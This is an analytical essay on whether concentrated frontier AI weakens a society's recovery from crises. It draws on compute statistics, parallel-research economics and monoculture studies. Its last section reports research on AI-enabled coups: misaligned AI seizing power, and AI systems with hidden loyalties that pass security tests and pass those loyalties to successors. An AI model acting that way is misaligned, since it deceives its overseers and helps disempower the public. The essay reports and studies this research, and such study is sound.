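# Concentration of AI capability and society's ability to recover from a crisis

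## What is concentrated and what recovery depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. At the end of 2026, a small number of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. The models can find flaws in widely used software and speed up research, so a society that has suffered a cyberattack, a war or a pandemic may well want them to help it recover. People who study this disagree about how such a society fares when so few organizations can build the models or decide who uses them. They disagree partly on substance and partly because they use the word "concentration" for several different things.

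### The layers of frontier AI

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print chip circuits onto silicon. The United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, those controls have kept SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, at the older 7-nanometre process. US chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy comes from there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), and China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

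An AI chip consists of a logic die that does the arithmetic and stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, joined by advanced packaging. Chip counts alone do not show which of these components is limiting supply, according to the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute whose data is the source of most figures in this field. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The American designer Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. China's main alternative is Huawei. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if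 Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Chips need buildings and electricity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 giant AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, and that China had three of the top 60. Most other rich countries have very little data centre capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation.

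Money explains some of this, but in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model, the speed of getting power matters more than its price. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre over $500 million across its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the scale latecomers must match is also rising.

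Developers turn all this into a model through training. They can train a large model with modest resources, but staying at the frontier takes far more. A South Korean consortium under SK Telecom trained a large model in about 73 days with at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to the project list in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By contrast, Epoch AI's 2025 records show plans for 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now the world's largest AI data centre. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), keeping up with the best models costs 2 to 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before.

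Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to CNAS. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Training a model produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters. Unlike everything upstream of it, this file can be copied. A thief who takes the parameters has the model, but still needs chips for inference, which means running the trained model to get answers.

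The last layer is access. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, while anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own machines. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed model.

### How much of the compute is where

According to CNAS, the United States and China together hold 90% of the compute needed to build and run frontier AI models. This is the most often quoted figure, and Woodward and Rogoyski also cite CNAS for it. CNAS took it from an Epoch AI dataset in which, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China had 15%. The figure is therefore older than it looks, and its several appearances count as one piece of evidence because they share a source.

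That dataset also had large gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that it covered 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance, but describes the split between countries as broadly right. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the dataset includes only verified systems and China discloses little.

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI published newer estimates that trace chips through customs records. They show that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

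The drop from 90% to 82% for the pair does not necessarily mean that compute has spread, because one count covers the clusters that Epoch AI could identify and the other covers where chips went. Customs records can also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

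Estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute vary accordingly. The older data imply a ratio of about five to one, and the newer count implies about seven to one, which is also Wang's figure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one. The rest of the world's share is probably more informative about recovery than this ratio. On the newer count, all other countries combined have received a little under a fifth of the world's AI compute.

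Even the United States is not self-sufficient. It depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer and Dutch machines, and CNAS concludes that no country can control all the inputs to frontier AI. Because the supply chain is concentrated at several layers and in several places, it has several single points of failure, components whose loss stops everything that depends on them.

### Capability, access and power

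An actor holds capability if it can build a frontier model or run one on machines it controls. An actor has access if it can use such a model, often on terms someone else sets. Power is stronger than either, because an actor with power can get the outcomes it wants even when everyone else resists.

These are easy to confuse because they overlap in ordinary times, but a hospital in Lisbon may use an American model all day and have no AI capability of its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many systems are available remotely. Ownership does not determine it either. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but its *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train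 on.

Someone can also have power over AI capability they did not build. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. At least as often, a developer has great capability but little power over its customers, because they can quickly move to an equally good rival.

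"Few actors" is also ambiguous. It may mean two states, or five data centre owners and a handful of developers, or the individuals who lead those states or companies, such as a president or chief executive. These counts are not interchangeable. A single government order can make five companies stop serving a foreign country if they are all under that government, but not if they are in five different countries. A company or state with a working board, courts or legislature also has more than one person who can say no, so concentration among companies is a poor guide to how many people make the decisions.

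Woodward and Rogoyski take states as their unit of analysis, calling the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". These terms are useful for questions about foreign access, but they are less useful for a citizen of a producer state who fears their own government.

### Absorbing, restoring and adapting

Societal resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, restore essential functions and adapt to changed conditions. Suppose an attacker shuts down a country's electricity grid. Hospitals with backup generators keep running, and households with food and water can wait. This ability to absorb the shock depends almost entirely on what people had in place beforehand. Engineers then restore the grid, which is hard work under pressure, but they already know how to run it. The country has to adapt if the old grid cannot be restored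 or would only fail again. It must then find a grid design, a way of paying for it and perhaps a different mix of industries that nobody there has tried.

Innovation, and therefore who can use the best tools for it, matters mostly to this last part. But the other parts can depend on innovation too. When a new pathogen is spreading, schools and hospitals may not return to normal until someone develops a vaccine. A previously unknown software flaw may keep the grid down until someone finds a fix.

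Frontier AI does not necessarily determine how well a society absorbs a crisis and recovers from it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but they describe the exposure as "prospective rather than immediate", because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A country can gain a lot of resilience without a frontier model by patching its systems and changing default passwords. Concentration is a stronger concern for long recoveries from unfamiliar shocks than for near-term ransomware attacks.

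### Three kinds of crisis

A regional shock, such as an earthquake, a local war or a cyberattack on one country, leaves most of the world intact. Help can come from outside, and the companies that hold frontier AI are probably still operating. The affected country needs to know whether those companies will give it access to their systems. The exception is a shock in a region that the AI supply chain depends on. Even a regional war over Taiwan would threaten the source of almost every leading AI chip.

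Political breakdown inside a state, such as a coup, a civil war, or a government that stops obeying its own courts, may leave the machines untouched. But if it happens in a producer state, one side may control the machines, and the people who most need new ideas for rebuilding their institutions may be the people that side wants to keep weak.

In a global catastrophe, there may be no unaffected region to send help. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population across a wide area but still allows eventual recovery, as with the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic. They call a risk existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. By that definition, no recovery policy could reverse an existential catastrophe. However, their existential cases include a stable totalitarian regime that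 no one can remove, under which most people might be alive and the power stations running. This is an extreme form of lock-in, a political or social arrangement that has become extremely hard to reverse, and a society could reach it through a crisis that looked recoverable at first.

### From costly infrastructure to dependence

The worry about concentration and recovery rests on a chain of four claims, each of which can fail separately.

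1. Frontier AI needs such costly infrastructure that only a few producers can afford it.
2. Those producers, or the governments over them, decide who has access.
3. Fewer groups can therefore try solutions to a new problem.
4. Recovery comes to depend on the survival and the goodwill of whoever holds the technology.

The claim about cost is well supported for 2026. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion this year on compute clusters, or about 2% of US GDP. It is less clear whether the claim will remain true. Epoch AI observes that the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, which leaves a lot of it for others, but that they may take a much larger share within a few years.

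Developers of closed models can control who uses them, but users can get around that control if a good enough open-weight model exists and they have the chips to run it.

Concentrated production of AI reduces the number of attempts at solving a crisis only if the producers ration access or their models steer everyone towards the same few ideas. A single developer can serve millions of users, so a world with three producers that serve anyone might have more people trying to find a solution than a world with thirty poorly funded producers. The solution also might not need frontier AI, in which case a society can lose access and still recover, perhaps more slowly.

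A country that depends on the holders can lose access in two ways, which call for different precautions. In the grid example, the developer's data centres may be down as well, leaving it unable to help even if it is willing. Spare copies of the model and spare hardware in other places guard against that loss. The data centres may also be working, but the developer or its government may refuse to help. The country then needs either a guarantee it can enforce or a system it can run by itself.

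People take one of four positions, depending on which of these claims they accept. Those who hold that concentration weakens recovery accept all of them, and put most weight on the loss of independent attempts. Those who fear lasting control by a small group accept that producers are few and decide who has access. They expect the holders' goodwill to end, so that control over AI becomes control over the society that needs it. Those who defend keeping frontier AI in few hands accept the same two claims but deny that concentration makes recovery harder on balance, because wide access would put dangerous capabilities in more hands and cause more crises. The fourth group thinks concentration will not last. They deny that high costs will keep the producers few, since methods spread and capabilities that were once at the frontier get cheaper. If they are right, the other three positions apply only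 for some years, and much depends on whether the crisis comes during that time.

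## The case that concentration weakens recovery

The case that concentration weakens recovery is older than AI. Economists worked out most of it between 1945 and 1986, in debates about central planning and how the US Air Force should develop aircraft. The argument is that nobody knows which remedy will work after an unfamiliar shock, so a society does better if many people can try remedies without needing permission or equipment from the same few organizations.

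### Knowledge that stays local

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind has all the facts on which an economy runs. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as who has an idle machine, which surplus stock could fill a gap when supplies stop, and which cargo ship is leaving half empty. A central planner sees these details only as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions which depend on such details should go to the "man on the spot".

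Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only when something changes. Central planning would be much easier if a country could fix its plans for years and keep to them. A great deal changes at once in a crisis, so if Hayek is right, central direction is hardest when governments most want to use it.

Hayek's argument supports wide access to frontier AI more than it supports having many producers. A model may hold much of the scientific knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts, but it has no information about which pumps at a flooded waterworks still run until someone there enters it. Hayek would have little objection to three producers that served every waterworks. He would object more if the producers, or their governments, decided which local problems the model could be used for. AI could also weaken his argument, because a central office with capable models can process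 a million detailed reports, while a planner in 1945 had to work from totals. The office would still depend on local people to notice the right things and report them honestly.

### Several attempts at once

Hayek wrote about facts that somebody already has, but in a crisis often nobody has the answer yet. Nelson studied that problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, the best route is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

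Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out an example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. An air force that builds one prototype can expect to spend $90 million over 58 months. If it builds two side by side, it is more likely to find a good design, and it can expect to spend $88 million over 50.8 months. The second prototype therefore pays for itself even if delay costs nothing. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. The same arithmetic gives six if each month costs $10 million, so urgency is a reason to try more approaches at once.

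Scherer points out that Nelson ignored the option of trying designs one after another. An air force that builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does, can expect to spend $80.4 million but needs 65.7 months. Building three prototypes in parallel costs about $91 million and takes about 46 months, so it is the better choice if each month of delay costs more than roughly $540,000.

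When one success is enough, several independent attempts can have a better chance than a single stronger one. If each of n independent teams has a chance p of solving a problem, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose five small teams each have a 20% chance, and a single, better-equipped centre has a 60% chance. The chance that at least one small team succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, which is higher than the centre's.

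These numbers are only illustrative, and small changes to them reverse the result:

| Who is searching | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| One centre that owns its model | 60% |
| Five independent teams, 20% each | 67% |
| The same five, all renting one model with a 20% chance of withdrawal | 54% |
| The same five, each renting from a different supplier, with separate 20% chances of withdrawal | 58% |
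| The same five, all renting one model, with a weaker model of their own to fall back on | 62% |
| Five independent teams, 15% each | 56% |

If all five teams rent the same model, and there is a 20% chance that the supplier withdraws it and leaves them with nothing, their joint chance of success falls to 0.8 × 67%, or 54%. The centre then has a better chance than the teams if it owns its model, but if it rents the same one, its chance falls to 48%, below theirs. Withdrawal is a realistic risk. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's two best models without warning when the company switched them off in June 2026, and had no contractual remedy. A fire at the supplier's data centre could have the same effect.

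Using five different suppliers helps, as long as no single government can stop them all. A weaker model that the teams can run themselves helps more. If it gives each team a 10% chance after a withdrawal, their joint chance is 62%, which is again higher than the centre's.

The result depends on scale as much as on independence. If each team has a 15% chance of success, the five together are less likely to succeed than the centre, even if they are fully independent. The break-even point is about 17%, so the centre does better if its size makes it more than about three and a half times as likely to succeed as any one team. This is a problem for the decentralist argument because frontier AI benefits from scale. We can't tell from the formula whether five laboratories with a fifth of the compute each would be nearly as good as one large laboratory at solving the problems a crisis would bring,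 or hopeless at it.

### Permission to try

People with a promising idea usually need someone to approve a budget, a licence or, in this case, the use of an AI model before they can test it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared hierarchies, where two reviewers must both approve a project, with polyarchies, where a project rejected by one reviewer can go to the other and either can approve it.

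Suppose two reviewers each pass 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. If one approval is enough, a good project is blocked only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects (1 − 0.2²) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7²) go ahead. If both must approve, 64% of good projects (0.8²) and 9% of bad ones (0.3²) go ahead.

The two systems reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, which happens for 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, letting either reviewer approve is better whenever a good project gains more than 1.31 times what a bad one loses. If only one in ten is good, the gain has to be almost 12 times the loss.

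In a crisis, failing to try something that works may well be worse than trying something that doesn't. A city that tries a water filter that does not work loses some money and perhaps a week, while a city that never tries the one that works may go without clean water for months. But some failed trials do much more damage. Engineers who reconnect an unstable section of a grid may bring down the rest of it, and nobody can withdraw a live vaccine that turns out to spread between people. It makes sense to require two approvals for trials like these. The argument for decentralization is most convincing for trials that are cheap, local and easy to stop.

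Sah and Stiglitz also show that reviewers become stricter when either can approve a project, because nobody will recheck what they pass and because many of the projects that reach them are another reviewer's rejects. If standards are fixed, a larger share of bad proposals weakens the case for letting either reviewer approve, but this effect can reverse when reviewers adjust their standards. In the case they solve exactly, where good projects gain as much as bad ones lose and errors of judgement follow a uniform distribution, letting either reviewer approve is the more profitable system with adjusted standards whenever fewer than half of the proposals are good, which is probably the usual situation after an unfamiliar shock.

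A research team that must persuade both its own government and the only AI supplier is in a hierarchy, while a team that can take a rejected request to another supplier is in something closer to a polyarchy. Most of the benefit comes from the first few suppliers. With the same numbers, a third supplier that could approve projects on its own would raise the share of good projects that go ahead by 3 percentage points and the share of bad ones by 15. The model is a good argument for having a few suppliers that decide independently, but a much weaker one for having hundreds.

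Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very able person at the top improves many appointments at once, and a poor one presumably worsens as many. Since a society cannot choose when a crisis comes, the quality of the people in charge at the time depends more on chance in a centralised society.

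### When everyone uses the same model

In both models, people make their mistakes independently. But five teams that all keep their access to the same AI model may still fail together if it leads them all away from the right answer. If there is a 20% chance that the answer lies in this common blind spot, the chance that at least one team finds it falls to 54%, the same as when the supplier may withdraw the model. Researchers call such reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop.

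Such reliance can do harm even in normal times. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. Employers who judge applicants separately may spot people the others missed, but they lose this advantage when they all use one ranking. Cost is one reason they do so anyway. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), few organizations can afford to build their own systems, and over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service.

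*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures shared failure by dividing the proportion of people whom every system in a group fails by the proportion expected by chance. If three systems each fail 10% of people, all three should fail one person in a thousand by chance. If all three instead fail ten in a thousand, the ratio is ten.

Renting models from different suppliers would probably help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on several datasets, the largest with 349 models, and finds that two models often agree even when both are wrong. Agreement is higher between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models, which people would want in an emergency.

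*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. This range overstates what the models have in common, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measures shared wrong answers more directly, but on only 46 questions. All four models answered six of these wrong. One comparison between providers found 12 shared wrong answers, too few for a statistically significant result.

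Raghavan has since become more doubtful about the general worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think a quick analogy with crops proves little, and doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people get shut out everywhere. On the other side, variety need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Black and colleagues, who found that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

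Most of this research is about hiring decisions, exam questions and forecasts. People trying to restart a power grid can test an answer and find out whether it works, so a shared mistake may delay them by a few days rather than stop them from finding a solution. Monoculture is more worrying where tests are slow or impossible, as with a new constitution or an economic policy.

One proposed remedy is a router that sends each query to whichever of thousands of specialised models suits it best. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea by appealing to Hayek and to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, outperforms any one of them. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which develops such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The theorem requires the voters to be independent,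 which current models do not seem to be, and a router that handles every query would itself be a single point of failure.

### Defences in many hands

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue on similar grounds against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By nonproliferation they mean policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or a ban on open-weight models. They would rather make society more resilient to damage from any source.

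Critics mainly object that nonproliferation is brittle. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce is badly placed if someone leaks a model's parameters or an adversary trains an equally good one. When many applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, as the writers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

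Narayanan and Kapoor's support for decentralisation rests partly on a prediction that AI will be a normal technology. They regard early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders as worthwhile under any future. They think open model releases and wider availability of AI for defence would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their prediction but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is not normal.

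In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. They cite automated bug-finding software as a precedent. It has outperformed humans for years and is free to download, yet it ended up mainly helping defenders, who had the same tools as attackers and knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that for a while during the transition, 15-year-olds could take down leading e-commerce sites.

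Most of this evidence concerns the misuse of AI. It gives good reason to think that broad defences can reduce the damage from an attack, but it does not show that a society with widely available AI would recover faster from a drought or a civil war.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a broader programme he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to choose those that do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims depend on each other, because someone can pose as the protector and keep power permanently when attack is easy, and a central authority's mistakes affect everyone when it runs the defence. His example is the World Health Organization, which, he writes, took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

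Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and similar early warnings have stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, people update pocket air testers to detect the new virus, and within weeks any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Air filters have already slowed transmission, and it is enough for 60% of people to wear masks when the testers beep and stay home when infected. This fictional example shows that recovery carried out by many people may need cheap equipment more than frontier AI. The only AI in the story is an assistant that runs on the user's own device.

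Buterin takes particularly seriously the objection that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build these defences and somebody has to slow down the dangerous work. He would start with legal liability. If that were not enough, he suggests that large-scale AI chips should stop running unless three international bodies all sign off every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour one country over another. But any one of them could stop all large-scale AI in the world by withholding its signature. If a society needed that AI to recover from a crisis, the safeguard would be the kind of single point of failure that decentralists warn about.

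### The open-weight statement of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released one that rivalled the best American models. On July 24 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a statement in favour of open weights. The signatories argue that limiting advanced AI to a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. They say that organizations that run their own models can control their data and avoid being locked into one provider, and that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They admit that developers cannot control a model after releasing its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

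Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the statement had 235 signatories by early August and interprets it as an attempt to head off government limits on open-weight models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, describes what some of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would like cheaper ones. OpenAI may be worried about officials deciding which models it can release.

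Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, but he disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more.

These interests may explain what the statement leaves out, though they do not make its argument wrong. An open-weight model could serve as the fallback that lifted the five teams from 54% to 62%, but only if they had chips to run it. The signatories include Nvidia and four of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute. The statement calls for wider access to compute for startups and researchers, but it does not mention the concentration of chips and data centres as a risk.

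### Duplication and coordination

The main objection to this argument is that independent actors waste effort and get in one another's way. Five teams may repeat the same failed experiment because nobody published the result, and five cities may bid against one another for the same electrical transformers.

Economists who accept the case for parallel research also recognise that it involves waste. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may well duplicate too much. Rivals may also try the same approach, since, according to *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge. If all five teams pick the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, their joint chance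 of success is 20% rather than 67%.

Hayek argued that prices solve the coordination problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. But he accepted that prices do this less well as they become more rigid. In a severe crisis, governments often cap prices and banks may not be working, so someone else has to coordinate. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarises a similar argument by the writer Alex Chalmers that decentralisation only works inside a framework that can coordinate local actors and intervene when things go wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many bodies to work together, and that the US government has not been good at this.

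Decentralists can reply that duplication is often less harmful than delay, as in Nelson's example, and that teams can share results while each still chooses what to try. Scherer found that learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for running them in parallel. Sharing also has a drawback, since teams that read the same early results may all drop the same idea because it looks unpromising.

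A single authority can also run several attempts in parallel. In the Second World War, the US government initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five by perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing one favourite early would have been risky. This is a serious problem for the decentralist case, because a society can have many approaches without many independent owners. But under a single authority, no approach can survive that authority's rejection. In November 1942 officials cancelled the plant for separating uranium by centrifuge, a method that had proved intractable. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

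## The case that a few could gain lasting control

An authority that rejects a good idea does lasting harm only if nobody can overrule or replace it. Voters, judges, rival politicians and mutinous soldiers have all overruled or replaced authorities, so a society that chose the wrong way out of a crisis could usually try another one later. Some researchers fear that concentrating AI capability in a few hands could make this impossible.

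*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power even if the AI does what its operators want. Much work on AI safety is instead about misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its operators did not intend. In the LessWrong post that introduced the report, Davidson and colleagues compare two scenarios. In the first, people build superhuman AI that turns out to be misaligned and power-seeking, and it seizes power for itself. In the second, a small group controls the superhuman AI, and it seizes power for them. Solving alignment would prevent the first scenario but not the second, which it might even make more likely, since the group could count on its AI to obey.

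### What counts as extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the term for cases that meet three conditions:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
2. They use that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The result becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

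An autocrat who uses AI to hunt down dissidents meets only the first two conditions if a general strike could still end their rule. A company that captures most of an industry's profits may meet only the first. The third condition matters most for recovery, because a society can survive a very bad government and rebuild if it can eventually remove that government.

Stead and Hobbs describe several ways to acquire such power. An actor may have better models than everyone else, because it gained a lead slowly, pulled ahead suddenly, or seized or hacked somebody else's systems. It may have chips and data centres that others lack. Or it may gain more from AI that everyone can use, as when a government combines an ordinary model with its existing security service. Wide access to models, which the decentralists recommend, does little against that last advantage, because dissidents with the same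 model would still have no security service.

### Rulers who no longer need helpers

Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which gives the population some power even under a harsh regime. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyber offence could make many of these people unnecessary.

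According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an overview of the field on LessWrong, scholars model coups as coordination problems. An officer may be shot for joining a coup that fails or for resisting one that succeeds, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters therefore have to persuade many people at once.

Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with an independent 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If AI systems replace all but five of them, the chance rises to 77%. Real officers influence one another, and most will go along once a coup seems to be working, so the 0.6% figure makes coups look harder than they are. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power because the plotters persuaded the other forces to stay out. Still, each person the plotters don't need is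 one fewer who might refuse or warn somebody.

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make such coups more likely. First, leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A head of state might do this openly, by insisting that military AI put the head of state's commands above the law. Second, leaders of an AI project could build in secret loyalties, so that a system passes its security tests and appears to respect the law while it works for them. If that system then helps design its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Third, a few officials or executives could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

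Rose Hadshar admits in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, that some of this still sounds far-fetched. She argues that competition or conflict between great powers could rush armed forces that would presumably otherwise be careful about handing weapons to autonomous systems, and that even rigorous tests of those systems might miss a secret loyalty. If so, the danger is greatest during a war, when a society is also most likely to need its institutions for recovery.

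Hadshar notes that mature democracies have almost never had coups, and that few democracies have turned fully into dictatorships. The LessWrong overview explains this record by a shared belief in legitimate government, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. All of these protect a democracy only while a usurper needs many people to cooperate. The record, though good evidence about countries with human armies and civil services, is therefore much weaker evidence about countries without them.

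### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they needed people to function. As AI becomes the more competitive choice for more tasks, managers and officials come under pressure to use it, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. Pressure in one area also adds to pressure in others. If a legislature tries to protect jobs, for example, companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on persuading legislators or the public to change their minds.

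The part of this argument about government revenue is often called the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of oil-dependent countries. Governments that tax wages have a selfish reason to look after their people because, as Hadshar puts it, healthier and happier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided nearly all the revenue, that reason would disappear. The LessWrong overview compares such governments to rentier states, most of them oil producers, which do not have a good political record.

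After an earthquake, a government whose revenue depends on wages has to rebuild homes, roads and hospitals so that people can return to work. If its revenue depends on data centres instead, it needs to repair those and their power supply. It may still rebuild the hospitals, out of decency or because it faces an election, but its budget no longer depends on doing so.

The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income if they come first. Citizens of today's democracies also still have the vote and most of their bargaining power, and could use both to decide who benefits from automation. Hadshar doubts that elections would be enough, because they are held years apart and AI could change things faster than that. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in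 December 2025, Hadshar described an America where elections continue and voters, who are getting richer, choose whoever offers them the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

Gradual disempowerment does not have to end with a few people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that humanity as a whole will lose influence over its institutions, and company owners and presidents could lose theirs too. This outcome might not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires an actor who gains power. Even so, the society would have just as much trouble changing course, and it could not solve the problem by overthrowing a ruler.

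### How a lead could grow

The arguments so far hold even if several developers have equally good AI. A developer that got far ahead of the others would have further advantages.

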